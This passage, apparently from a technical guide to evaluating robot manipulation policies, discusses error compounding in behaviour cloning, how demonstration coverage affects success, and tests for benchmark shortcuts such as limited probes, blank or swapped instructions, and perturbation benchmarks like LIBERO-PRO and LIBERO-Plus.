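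Two later results change how much weight the quadratic bound deserves. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the negative log-likelihood loss and bounded the error on whole trajectories, instead of adding up errors step by step. For an expert whose actions are deterministic, the expected loss is at most a constant times

R ln|Π| / n,

where R is the largest total payoff in a trial, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. For a pass/fail score R is 1, and the length of the task drops out entirely. For a payoff at every step R equals H, so the loss grows in proportion to length and not with its square.

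These results assume that the expert's policy is among the candidate policies and that the learner uses the same parameters at every time step. If it fits a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth returns. Foster and colleagues also cloned experts at a simulated walking task and an Atari game, using several trial lengths. After adjusting scores for trial length, they found that the clones' shortfall from the expert did not grow as trials got longer.

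In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) object that guarantees of this kind rely on matching the expert's actions exactly, which isn't feasible when actions are continuous. By that standard, a policy that moves the gripper 3.01 mm where the expert moved it 3.00 mm is wrong. They prove that for some systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in execution that are exponentially larger in H than its errors on the expert's states. This holds even where the effect of a single disturbance dies out by itself.

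The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own system and destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate either expert badly. Any smooth policy that imitates well therefore turns small errors into large ones in one of the two systems.

The theorem does not apply to policies that execute chunks of actions or that sample their actions, as Diffusion Policy does. In a simulation of one such hard system, Diffusion Policy accumulated less error than an ordinary cloned network, and executing chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error further. Simple cloning also works if the expert's trajectories are *spread* enough to fill a region around the path instead of tracing a thin line. If the system itself is unstable and the demonstrations are not spread, no method that learns from recordings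 alone can avoid the problem.

These are worst cases, not measurements of robot arms, but they suggest that the width of the demonstrated region matters as well as the number of recordings in it. *RoboManipBaselines* (Murooka, Motoda et al., 2025) offers some practical support. It describes a method in which a person demonstrates a task once and the robot generates more trajectories around that recording. Across several tasks, success rose from 36% to 82%, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of spread from the effect of having more data.

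### What more demonstrations buy

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested four policies on one physical task, in which a low-cost arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red balls. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations with the balls in pseudorandom positions. Cowling held out 25 and arranged the rest in subsets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200, each containing all the smaller ones. Every trained model attempted the same ten placements.

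| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/40 | 16/40 | 2/40 | 0/20 |
| 25 | 11/40 | 28/40 | 4/40 | 6/20 |
| 50 | 18/40 | 27/40 | 21/40 | 25/50 |
| 100 | 37/40 | 30/40 | 14/40 | 6/30 |
| 200 | 35/40 | 29/40 | 15/40 | 12/30 |

ACT, trained from scratch, learned almost entirely from these demonstrations and improved steeply as more were added. π0.5 had already trained on a large collection of data from many robots, and it led ACT by about 40 percentage points at 12 and 25 demonstrations. ACT was ahead at 100 and 200, but 40 rollouts per cell are too few to be sure it was better. The task demonstrations are only part of what a pretrained policy's training data covers, and an evaluator usually can't map the rest.

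The dips in the other two columns have little to do with placement. SmolVLA's arm often never started moving, and most of Diffusion Policy's drop at 100 demonstrations came from one training run that failed all 20 rollouts. Cowling also kept the number of training steps fixed, so a model with 200 demonstrations saw each frame about 17 times less often than one with 12. A flattening curve could therefore reflect too little training.

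Recordings of the failures show what kind of data was missing. ACT closed its gripper away from the ball in 47 of 60 rollouts with 12 demonstrations but reached the ball in all 60 with 200, as one would expect if the smaller set sampled ball positions too sparsely. From 25 demonstrations upwards, π0.5 reached the ball in 37 or 38 of 40 rollouts but carried it in only 28 to 31, so more examples of difficult grasps would probably have helped it more than more ball positions.

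More demonstrations don't always raise the success rate. Murooka and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for three policies on three simulated tasks, with five training runs each. In many pairings of policy and task, success did not rise steadily, and in some it fell. They suggest that a single task may need only a few demonstrations, and that the extra variety in a larger set doesn't necessarily help. Their results varied widely between training runs, so some of the drops may be noise.

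A large dataset may cover very few object positions. In *Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the version of OpenVLA that its developers had fine-tuned on LIBERO-Object. They switched off the benchmark's stored starting states and ran ten trials with the target object at each of ten positions. Six of the positions were from the standard layout, including two where OpenVLA had seen the target in training, and the other four were new.

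OpenVLA succeeded only at the two trained positions, and never in more than half of the trials. At the start of each trial the arm went to one of those two positions, apparently at random, wherever the object was. Removing the other objects from the scene made almost no difference. By the coordinates Pang and colleagues list, the nearest untrained position is only about 7 cm from a trained one, centre to centre.

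Switching off the stored states also shifted the scene slightly. That shift may have lowered the scores at the trained positions, but it can't easily explain why the arm kept reaching for places where there was no object. OpenVLA is an older model, so the result is better evidence about narrow data than about current policies, although Ide and colleagues found a similar weakness in X-VLA when they displaced the target.

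The best-known scaling study of breadth is by Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024). According to Cowling's summary, they found that generalisation to new environments and objects follows a rough power law in the number of training environments and objects, and that this variety matters far more than the number of demonstrations. In a power law each doubling has the same proportional effect, so going from 4 kitchens to 8 helps about as much, proportionally, as going from 32 to 64. Similarly, Dreczkowski and colleagues found that a cloned policy gained more from a variety of tasks than from extra recordings of the same ones. Cowling's more recent, related study took all its data from one table, so it measures density and not breadth.

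### Success against distance

For a follow-up in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) worked out where the balls had been in every recorded demonstration. The balls lay on a board with a 50 mm grid. Software located the grid in the front camera's image, calculated the camera's position from it, and fitted a sphere of known size to each ball. Positions estimated from two frames of the same recording typically agreed to within 0.7 mm.

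The median distance from a held-out ball to the nearest training ball was 19 mm with 12 demonstrations, 12 mm with 50 and 5 mm with 200. For points scattered at random over a surface, this distance should shrink with the square root of their number, by a factor of about 4 between 12 and 200. The measured factor is 3.8. Halving the distance therefore takes about four times as many demonstrations, or about eight times as many if the object's angle also matters.

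Cowling then compared the distances for the ten test placements with their success rates, pooled over policies and dataset sizes. The two hardest placements, with success rates of 22% and 25%, were 60 mm and 38 mm from the nearest ball in the 12-demonstration set. The easiest, at 45%, was 9 mm away. The rank correlation between success and distance was −0.63 across the ten placements (p = 0.053).

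The pattern weakened when Cowling looked at each dataset size separately. The correlation was −0.53 with 12 demonstrations and +0.15 with 200, when every placement was within about 11 mm of a training example. The average over the five sizes was −0.26 (p = 0.08). This would be expected if distance limits success only when it exceeds what the task tolerates, but ten placements are too few to establish that. The hardest placement was partly out of the camera's view, which alone could explain its low score. Pooling the policies also adds noise, because rollouts in which the arm never moved count as failures at every distance.

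### Making the map

An evaluator can do the same for other tasks by listing the factors, mapping the demonstrations, computing distances and plotting success against them.

The list should include every factor that could vary where the robot will work, even those that never varied in the demonstrations. The seven kinds of change in *LIBERO-Plus* (2026) make a good checklist, including some that are easy to forget, such as the arm's starting pose. If every recording used one camera position, breadth in that factor is zero, and any test with a moved camera is outside the data.

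The next step is to find the value of each factor in every demonstration. It's best to measure these values from the recordings, as Cowling did, because the instructions given to the demonstrator only describe what should have happened. Cowling found, for example, that the camera had shifted by about 5 mm between the fourth and fifth of nine recording sessions. For factors without a natural scale, such as the type of object, a table of counts is enough.

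Distances need a common scale. Let x_j be the value of factor j in the test condition, x_ij its value in demonstration i, and s_j the error in that factor that the task tolerates. The distance to the nearest demonstration is

d = the smallest value, over all demonstrations i, of √[Σ ((x_j − x_ij) / s_j)²].

Suppose a grasp tolerates 20 mm of position error and 15° of rotation error. A test object that is 10 mm and 30° from its nearest demonstration has d = √((10/20)² + (30/15)²) = 2.1. One that is 30 mm away with no difference in rotation has d = 1.5. Without dividing by the tolerances, the same formula would give 31.6 and 30, and the two tests would look about equally hard.

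The formula compares a test with each demonstration on all the factors together. Checking the nearest position and the nearest angle separately can make a test look well covered when no single demonstration is close to it. For example, one demonstration might have the cup 10 mm from its test position but facing the other way, while another has it at exactly the right angle but across the table.

Finally, the evaluator runs the policy at a range of distances and plots the success rate in each distance band, with a separate curve for each policy and each training set. The test conditions should be chosen to fill every band, because conditions drawn at random from a densely covered workspace will nearly all be close to a demonstration and leave the far bands empty. A policy that recalls its data should do well up to d ≈ 1 and fail soon after, so a curve that stays high at d = 3 is evidence that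 the policy adapts. It also helps to mark whether each test lies between demonstrations or beyond the edge of the demonstrated area. In Cowling's data, one test ball was only 6 mm from a training ball but just outside the area that the training balls enclosed.

Starting conditions don't show whether the demonstrations cover recovery. To check this, the evaluator can record the states in each rollout and compute the distance from each to the nearest demonstrated state. If the distance stays small in successful rollouts and climbs before failures, the policy is drifting away from the demonstrated states and not returning, and the obvious demonstrations to add are ones that begin from the states it drifts into. A failure at a small distance needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues suggest checking the length of the action chunks, the observation history and the training choices as well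 as coverage.

### How the map can mislead

Distance from the demonstrations is useful only if it reflects what makes the task hard for the policy. Pixel distance is a poor choice because dimming the lights changes nearly every pixel, while moving a small cup by 5 cm changes only a few. The dim scene would be farther from the data than the scene with the moved cup, although the moved cup would be harder for many policies. Distances between a network's internal features may be better, but if those features don't depend on the cup's position, moving the cup won't change the distance.

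The right scale can also differ between policies. Cowling ran the main tests in dimmer light than the demonstrations, then repeated some in matching light. For models trained on the unedited recordings, matching the light raised Diffusion Policy's successes from 2 to 8 in 50 and lowered SmolVLA's from 15 to 10 in 50. Either change could be due to chance, but it would be hard to justify using the same lighting tolerance for both policies.

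Correlated factors cause a subtler problem. Suppose a team records 50 demonstrations in one kitchen, always with a red mug on the left, and 50 in another, always with a blue mug on the right. A summary of the data would list two kitchens, two mugs and two positions, but the data contain only two of the eight possible combinations. A policy could get every demonstration right by using the wallpaper to decide whether to reach left or right. Adding 50 more recordings in each kitchen would raise the density but leave this shortcut in place. Merging datasets from several laboratories can create the same problem on a larger scale if each laboratory has its own room, camera and habits.

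A table that crosses every pair of factors shows which combinations the demonstrations lack, and the evaluator can test those directly. If a red mug on the right of the first kitchen makes the arm reach left, the policy is not using the mug to decide where to go. Choosing each factor independently while recording is a better solution. Cowling's operator recorded in nine sessions with slightly different lighting and drew new ball positions in each one, so the lighting did not predict where the ball was.

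Filling every cell soon takes a lot of demonstrations, and it may not be necessary. With ten placements and five kinds of lighting, a team could record all ten placements under one light and then one placement under each of the other four. These 14 demonstrations include every placement and every kind of lighting, but only 28% of the 50 combinations. They are enough if the policy can combine what it learned about placement with what it learned about lighting. The other 36 combinations are the natural test set, and the evaluator should report the success rate on them separately from the rate on the 14 that the policy has seen.

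## How to check whether a benchmark can be passed without the skill

A policy that uses the wallpaper to decide where to reach will pass any test set in the kitchens it was trained in, but it will fail in a new one. Relying on the wallpaper is a *shortcut*, a way to score well on a benchmark without the skill it was designed to measure. An evaluator can look for shortcuts by testing a policy that cannot have the skill, or by removing or contradicting one of a policy's inputs and checking whether its behaviour changes.

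### Scoring a deliberately limited policy

Computer vision researchers found that in an early benchmark for answering questions about pictures, a model could get 87% of the questions beginning "Do you see a …" right by always answering yes, without looking at the picture. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* and apply the same reasoning to five robot benchmarks.

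The *probe* is a policy with about 90 million parameters, compared with about 3 billion for π0.5. Its image encoder, DINOv2, feeds a small network that outputs actions. The probe has no language encoder, no pretraining on large robot datasets and no diffusion or flow matching.

The probe still needs an input that identifies the task. LIBERO draws its instructions from a fixed public list, so Jiang and colleagues gave each one a number. "Put the bowl on the stove" might be task 4. The probe uses the number to look up an embedding, a set of values that start out random and are learned during training, with no language model involved. The rules allow this because the test uses the same sentences as the training data.

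| Benchmark | Probe | Best published imitation result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 100% | 100% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN (chains of five tasks, unseen table scene) | 3.24 of 5 | 4.78 of 5 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (two-armed tasks, randomised scenes) | 59.4% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa (kitchen tasks) | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv (simulated copies of real robot set-ups) | 0% | 97.9% |

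On three of the four LIBERO suites, the probe scores within a point of the best result, so a high score on those suites is no evidence that a policy can read instructions, or that it needed a large model or large-scale pretraining. The probe does need to know which task to do, especially on LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene. But a task number is enough, and the probe could not follow an instruction outside the benchmark's list.

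The scores are somewhat inflated because Jiang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each suite, tested several saved versions and reported the best. The versions from the end of training scored 98.2%, 99.4%, 94.8% and 88.0%. Selecting the best version would be unfair when comparing two methods, but the question here is whether any small policy can reach the score, and LIBERO's rules let every entrant select the same way.

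Jiang and colleagues compare LIBERO to a written driving test that people can pass by memorising the answers, and they don't conclude that high-scoring policies lack the skill. Passing the test doesn't show that someone can drive, but some who pass are good drivers.

A low probe score is harder to interpret, because the probe lacks several things and the score doesn't show which of them mattered. The cause may also be a gap in the training data. CALVIN cuts its demonstrations into short labelled segments, and a segment for lifting a block may begin with the gripper already above the block. A probe given only the task number may therefore have no training examples of the approach and be unable to perform that movement in the test.

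The SimplerEnv probe was also a different policy. Jiang and colleagues gave it a pretrained text encoder because BridgeData V2, the benchmark's usual training data, has no short list of instructions. The probe's score of 0% rules out one shortcut to passing the benchmark, but Jiang and colleagues found another.

### Training right beside the test

SimplerEnv tests policies in simulation, while BridgeData V2 contains recordings of a real robot arm. A high score on SimplerEnv does not by itself show that a policy can bridge the gap between the two, because SimplerEnv does not restrict the training data. An entrant can avoid the gap by training on demonstrations collected in the simulator.

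Jiang and colleagues ran this check on a benchmark whose four tasks for this arm each have 24 fixed starting states. For each state, a scripted expert recorded five demonstrations, with the objects shifted by up to 2.5 mm and turned by up to 15°. The researchers then trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy on each task's 120 demonstrations. The four policies succeeded in 91 of 96 rollouts. The earlier reported result for X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion parameters and broad pretraining, was 92 of 96.

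The researchers tuned their demonstration generator to get a high score, and they present 91 of 96 as proof that such a policy exists, not as an unbiased estimate of its success rate. Their policy and the probe are both small and have nearly the same design, but the probe scored 0% after training on real recordings, while theirs scored 95% after training on demonstrations generated close to the test conditions. The training data explain most of that difference.

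A high score on SimplerEnv can therefore come from real generalisation or from nearby training data, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Jiang and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers either fix the training set or ask each entrant to report how close the training data are to the test. The distance to the nearest demonstration would be a suitable measure.

### Resampling inside the training range

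A test can also be easy because it uses a small, fixed part of the conditions in the training data. In CALVIN's most common test, the policy trains on three table scenes and attempts chains of five instructed tasks on a fourth. The blocks start in many positions and orientations during training, but always in the same ones during the test.

Jiang and colleagues drew new starting poses from the training range and left everything else alone:

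| Policy | Tasks completed, official poses | Tasks completed, resampled poses | Chains fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 of 5 | 3.14 of 5 | 71% → 46% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 of 5 | 2.50 of 5 | 43% → 30% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 of 5 | 1.87 of 5 | 21% → 15% |

They point out that newer policies lost more, but the losses are similar as a proportion of tasks completed (25%, 23% and 21%), and the ranking didn't change. The losses are therefore good evidence that the official score overstates performance across the training range, but weak evidence that newer policies are more specialised to the official poses.

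Results are easier to interpret when the test poses stay inside the range of the demonstrations. On LIBERO-PRO or LIBERO-Plus, new conditions may lie outside the training data, so a drop in success may just reflect weak generalisation. A pose inside the range can still be far from any demonstration, so the evaluator should also check how densely the demonstrations cover the area around it.

The researchers first reran SimplerEnv's official block-stacking test on their own computers, so that differences in hardware and time limits would not affect the comparison. They then reversed the instruction from green on yellow to yellow on green, put the blocks on top of other blocks, or randomised the positions of the blocks and the arm. All three changes also occur in BridgeData V2. Each figure comes from 288 rollouts.

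| Policy | Official test, rerun | Reversed colours | Raised blocks | Random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 21% | 10% | 22% | 11% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 25% | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| X-VLA | 60% | 53% | 31% | 56% |
| Dexbotic | 45% | 48% | 27% | 39% |

The success rates of the two weaker policies fell most when the colours or positions changed. The stronger two coped fairly well with those changes but did much worse with raised blocks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that, with a single fixed camera, a policy can't easily judge height and may act as if every block sits on the table. The official test can't reveal this because its blocks are always on the table.

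The result was different on LIBERO. Researchers generated new starting states with the benchmark's own program and ran three policies 10,000 times each. Each policy's success rate changed by less than a percentage point. This shows that the policies haven't overfitted to the stored states, but it is weak evidence about whether those states are varied enough, because the new ones came from the same narrow region. Ide and colleagues used larger displacements, outside that region, and these did separate X-VLA from π0.5. An evaluator should therefore resample from the range of the training data or of the intended use, and not only from the benchmark's own generator.

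### Blank and meaningless instructions

The probe shows what a benchmark requires. An evaluator can find out what a particular policy uses by removing an input. *LIBERO-Plus* reports that blanking the instruction barely changed success on LIBERO-Object for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the test on three VLAs in *When Vision Overrides Language*. Each cell gives success with the instruction, then without it.

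| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 → 83.2% | 98.4 → 98.2% | 97.9 → 10.0% | 94.5 → 85.0% |
| π0 | 96.8 → 28.0% | 98.8 → 26.8% | 95.8 → 3.4% | 85.2 → 15.6% |
| π0.5 | 98.8 → 68.2% | 98.2 → 56.6% | 98.0 → 10.2% | 92.4 → 71.6% |

*LIBERO-Plus* reports OpenVLA-OFT's one large drop in the Long suite, but Fang and colleagues find it in Goal, which is more plausible. As Hou and Zhao (2026) point out in *LangGap*, if a scene supports k equally common tasks, a policy that ignores language can succeed at most 1/k of the time. For Goal that limit is 10%, almost exactly what OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 scored.

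In the suites other than Goal, the image can identify the task. A policy that never receives an instruction could therefore in principle complete all 30 of those tasks and one of the ten in Goal, or 31 of 40 (77.5%). OpenVLA-OFT averaged 69.1% without instructions, close to that limit.

A large drop in success with a blank instruction doesn't show that a policy understands its instructions, because it may never have seen an empty string. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that SmolVLA fell from 89.2% on LIBERO-Object to 0 successes in 500 rollouts with a blank instruction, although the task can be inferred from the scene. It also failed all 12 trials with a one-word or irrelevant prompt. The policy depends on its instruction, but in a brittle way, which is consistent with its collapse in an earlier test when two neutral words were added.

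Blank-instruction scores also vary between studies. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 scored 56.6% in Fang and colleagues' study and 31.6% in Grant and colleagues' study, which started all 50 rollouts of each task from the same state. An evaluator should compare normal and blank conditions run in the same set-up, instead of using a baseline from another study.

Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the robot followed nearly the same path. They took this as a sign of memorisation. However, the scene itself identified the task, and they gave examples but no success rates. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), the follow-up benchmark, states that such observations do not by themselves establish memorisation.

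*Encoded but Not in Control* separates the effect of nouns from that of whole sentences. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 succeeded 98.0% of the time with the original instruction, 81.5% with random nouns in place of the object names, and 11.7% with an unrelated sentence. The policy could still mostly tell the tasks apart without the right nouns, so it may be recognising the pattern of a familiar sentence, much as the probe looks up a task number.

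Blank and garbled instructions can show whether a policy needs the text at all, but not whether it would follow a different request. Testing that requires an instruction that contradicts the scene.

### Swapped instructions

In a swap test, the evaluator leaves the scene unchanged and gives the instruction for another task the robot could do there. It's important to record what the policy does as well as whether it succeeds.

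| What the policy does | What this suggests | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The newly instructed task | The instruction decides between these tasks | The policy recognises a familiar sentence |
| The scene's usual task | The scene decides | Training never required the instruction in this scene |
| Neither | The conflict disrupts the policy | The policy never learned the motion for the new task |

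Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, ran 21,350 rollouts of OpenVLA-OFT and checked the success conditions of every task in the scene to see which one the policy had completed. When they changed the instruction on LIBERO-Goal, the policy completed the new task 97% of the time. The rate was 74% when they kept only the content words and 10–13% with gibberish or no text. Without a meaningful instruction, the policy defaulted to turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it.

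On LIBERO-Object, the same design of policy ignored the instructions. Each task there has its own arrangement of objects, so the layout predicts the target. The policy completed the scene's usual task in 97–100% of rollouts and the instructed one in 0–1%, even when the instruction clearly named another object in view. A single policy trained on all four suites followed swapped instructions 98% of the time on LIBERO-Goal and 0% on LIBERO-Object.

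The conclusion in *LIBERO-Plus* that models tend to ignore language completely is too broad, because a policy can have a working language input and not use it in scenes where it never needed to.

π0.5 behaved less consistently. On LIBERO-Object scenes, Xie and Alanwar found that it completed the instructed task 28% of the time, the usual task 30% and neither 42%. Three other groups also swapped the target in these scenes, and π0.5 completed the new task in 5.8%, 11.5% and 37.7% of rollouts. The groups chose different substitute objects and did not all use the same trained weights, so the figures aren't directly comparable. All of them are far below its normal 98% or so.

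The problem also appears on real robots. *Encoded but Not in Control* reports that in six scenes, π0.5 completed the newly requested task 5.8% of the time and the original one 74.2%. For GR00T N1.7, another VLA, the figures were 3.3% and 90.8%.

A failure on the new task could mean the policy can't perform it. Fang and colleagues tested this by removing the object the policy had learned to pick up in each scene and keeping the new instruction. Average success across three policies doubled from 20% to 40%, and the gripper touched the right object in 64.4% of rollouts, up from 39.0%. Competition from the familiar object therefore caused a good part of the failures. The 60% of rollouts that still failed may include tasks the policies can't do.

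Hou and Zhao added 59 tasks to LIBERO's existing scenes and found that π0.5 succeeded on 21.4% of rollouts, compared with 93.8% on the original tasks. When they changed only the destination, for instance from the plate to the stove, it succeeded in none of 260 attempts. This is strong evidence that the policy can't carry out the new requests, but weaker evidence that it ignored the instructions, without a record of where it put the object instead.

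A negated instruction is an easier contradiction to test. Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do the task, and it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 rollouts. But its training data presumably contained few negated instructions, so this failure is less surprising than picking up the wrong object.

### Why a policy ignores an input

The training data explain much of this behaviour. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. *LangForce* (2026) uses a standard inequality from information theory:

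I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side is how much the instruction and the action reveal about each other once the image is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction remains given the image. On LIBERO-Goal, ten instructions are equally likely given the opening image, so H = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. On LIBERO-Object, the layout determines the instruction, so H is zero and no image in the demonstrations calls for different actions depending on the instruction.

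*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) argues that in most VLA datasets, a policy can often guess the instruction from the images. Each recording has many images and one instruction, and if a drawer is in view, the instruction is probably to open or close it. Even in LIBERO-Goal demonstrations, the instruction becomes clear as the arm approaches its target.

The inequality shows that the data don't reward using the instruction, but a pretrained model may use it anyway, and π0.5 sometimes does. *LangForce* therefore goes too far in concluding that training of this kind prevents a model from learning to use language beyond what the image already provides.

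Xie and Alanwar tried to confirm the explanation by painting a small coloured square in the corner of every LIBERO-Goal training image, with a different colour for each task. The image now identified the task, so if predictability alone decided which input a policy uses, the policy should have started to ignore its instructions. It still followed swapped instructions 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained without the squares. They suggest that the pretrained language pathway already fitted the data, so the policy didn't need to learn the new cue. When either of two inputs is sufficient, a policy seems to rely on the one it can already use.

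*Encoded but Not in Control* reports that a simple classifier could identify the newly requested object almost perfectly from π0.5's internal representation of the instruction, even though the robot went for the old one. This rules out the explanation that the information about the new target was lost. Fine-tuning had shifted these representations from being organised mainly by target towards being organised by scene, but the paper does not claim that this shift caused the failures.

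So a policy that ignores a redundant instruction may be doing what it learned from its training data. This may not matter for a machine that does one job at each workstation, but it matters a great deal for a home robot. An evaluator of a home robot should report it as a failure to follow instructions in that scene, without concluding that the policy can't use language anywhere.

### Removing objects and camera images

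The same approach works for vision. Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from the scene, and the arm still reached for the dressing's usual position and closed on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup.

Removing the target is a confusing test, because no demonstration shows what to do without one. A policy that locates objects well might still reach for the usual spot when it finds nothing. Moving the target is better because there is still a correct place to reach, so a reach towards the old position is much stronger evidence that the policy isn't using the object's location. Replacing the target with a different object while a copy of the target is visible elsewhere would also leave a correct place to reach.

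*LIBERO-Plus* replaced all camera images with black frames, and success fell almost to zero. When it blacked out only the fixed camera, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts using the wrist camera. This explains why dimming the scene does little harm to some policies, since the wrist camera's close-up view changes less. A high score under altered lighting therefore does not prove that a policy can interpret the whole scene.

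### Making the shortcut fail

The visual question-answering benchmark was fixed by pairing similar pictures that had different answers to the same question. A robot benchmark can do the same by making several tasks possible in every scene, so that the instruction determines which one the robot should do. Hou and Zhao built their benchmark on this principle.

*MESA* (2026) varies the objects and their placements widely between trials, and includes a check that other benchmarks could copy. The check gave π0.5 a random instruction from the benchmark in each trial. The success rate fell substantially, and the policy succeeded only when it happened to attempt the right task.

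Testing a policy with unrelated sentences as instructions is worthwhile even when a limited probe scores poorly. On RoboTwin 2.0, the probe scored about 60%, far below the best policies. But π0.5 still succeeded 48.9% of the time in the standard scenes with unrelated sentences, compared with 72.8% with the normal instructions. RoboTwin 2.0 is hard for reasons other than language, and in many of its scenes a policy doesn't need to read the instruction.

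Changing the training data in the same way is harder. Hou and Zhao fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations of new tasks in old scenes. With one new task, the model's success rate on that task rose from 3.75% to 90%, which it could have achieved by memorising one more motion. With five new tasks, it reached 28%. With 16 new tasks and the 40 original ones, it reached 27.5%, hardly better than the 26.2% it scored before fine-tuning.

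Policies trained on LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share one scene, follow swapped instructions almost every time. This suggests that ignoring the instruction is not a fundamental limit of current models, though Hou and Zhao see it as one. Their largest run added only 16 new tasks, spread over scenes from three suites, though these tasks supplied more than half of the demonstrations. At least six of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes still had a single task, so the policy could go on ignoring the instruction there.

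## How to test a policy by changing the conditions it was trained in

A *perturbation test* measures how far a policy's skill extends beyond its demonstrations. The evaluator takes a task the policy has learned, changes one of its conditions by a known amount and counts how often the policy still succeeds. Blanking or contradicting an instruction shows whether the policy uses it.

### The method

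The test has four steps:

1. Choose a trained task that the policy completes nearly every time.
2. Change one thing, such as where the target object stands, and leave everything else alone.
3. Check that the task is still possible, for example by having a person or a scripted expert complete it.
4. Repeat with changes of several sizes, including zero, and plot the success rate against the size.

The runs at size zero are a control. They should use the same code as the changed runs, so that a low score at size zero reveals a fault in the test rather than a weakness in the policy.

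In a made-up example, an evaluator moves the target object by up to 20 cm and tests two policies:

| Displacement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 98% | 95% |
| 2 cm | 97% | 95% |
| 5 cm | 40% | 92% |
| 10 cm | 0% | 60% |
| 20 cm | 0% | 0% |

With no displacement, A is three points ahead, but the tests at 5 cm and 10 cm show that B copes with much larger displacements than A does. When every policy scores zero, as both do at 20 cm, a smaller change is needed to rank them.

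One way to summarise such a curve is the size at which success falls to half its starting value. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives about 4.5 cm for A and 12 cm for B.

COLOSSEUM, which Pumacay and colleagues released in 2024, was a forerunner of the benchmarks below. According to *LIBERO-Plus*, COLOSSEUM automatically varied the layout, background, lighting and camera in RLBench, another simulated benchmark.

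### Moving the objects in LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO by changing LIBERO's tasks in five ways. They altered the colour, texture or size of objects, moved the objects, paraphrased the instruction, changed the background or lighting, or redesigned the task with new goals and objects. Only the last gives the policy a different task. Evaluators can combine the other four freely, but they can't combine them with task changes because the resulting task might be impossible.

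Each change must alter the task by more than a minimum ε but stay within a limit δ, which the designers set separately for each kind of change. Raising δ produces harder versions of the same task, so an evaluator can plot results against δ.

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 rollouts per task. All three had scored above 90% on the standard test. Their success rates fell close to zero when the objects moved or the task changed, even when the new task used only elements from the training data. Changing the objects' appearance or the wording of the instructions lowered success less, and the effect of a new background varied between models.

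The one clear exception was π0.5, which succeeded in 38% of rollouts on LIBERO-Goal after the objects were moved, while OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. The benchmark's headline result, a drop in success rate from over 90% to 0.0%, therefore does not hold for every policy.

The displacement curve shows the same difference in more detail. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped sharply once the object had moved more than 0.2 units, and soon reached zero. π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4 units, then also fell to zero. A single test at 0.5 units would have missed this difference. If the curve were in centimetres, an evaluator could compare the displacement with the spread of the demonstrations.

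Zhou and colleagues also tested a model on two tasks joined together. It could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on separately, but it consistently failed when one instruction asked for both. They concluded that the model does not understand how the subtasks fit together. Another possible explanation is a gap in the demonstrations. A policy trained on the stove task only from its usual starting pose may fail when its arm starts above a bowl it has just put down.

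### What a drop in success shows

The low scores alone don't establish memorisation, though Zhou and colleagues interpret them as evidence of it. On LIBERO-Object, where the target's position barely varies, moving it by several centimetres takes it outside the range of the demonstrations. A policy could score zero there because it copies demonstrated motions, or because it interpolates well between demonstrations but extrapolates badly.

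The path of the arm is better evidence. Zhou and colleagues observed that the hand went to the object's old position even when the object had been moved only slightly. This suggests recall, which the similarity score described earlier would measure.

To check whether a policy has overfitted to the *test*, the evaluator has to draw new test conditions from inside the training range, as Jiang and colleagues did with CALVIN. A drop outside that range is not evidence of this kind of overfitting. A policy could pass the check and still fail on LIBERO-PRO, which would mean that its standard score accurately measures performance in familiar conditions but its skill does not extend far beyond them.

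This distinction affects how to respond to a low score. A policy that has overfitted to a fixed set of test states needs a fresh test, while one that generalises weakly needs more varied demonstrations or a different design.

### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO-Plus covers more kinds of change than LIBERO-PRO. It tests ten policies, and the table gives the success rates of three. The middle one is a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera.

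| Change | What varies | OpenVLA-OFT | Without wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Camera | Position and direction of the fixed camera | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Starting pose | Angles of the arm's joints | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% |
| Wording | Longer or less direct instructions | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% |
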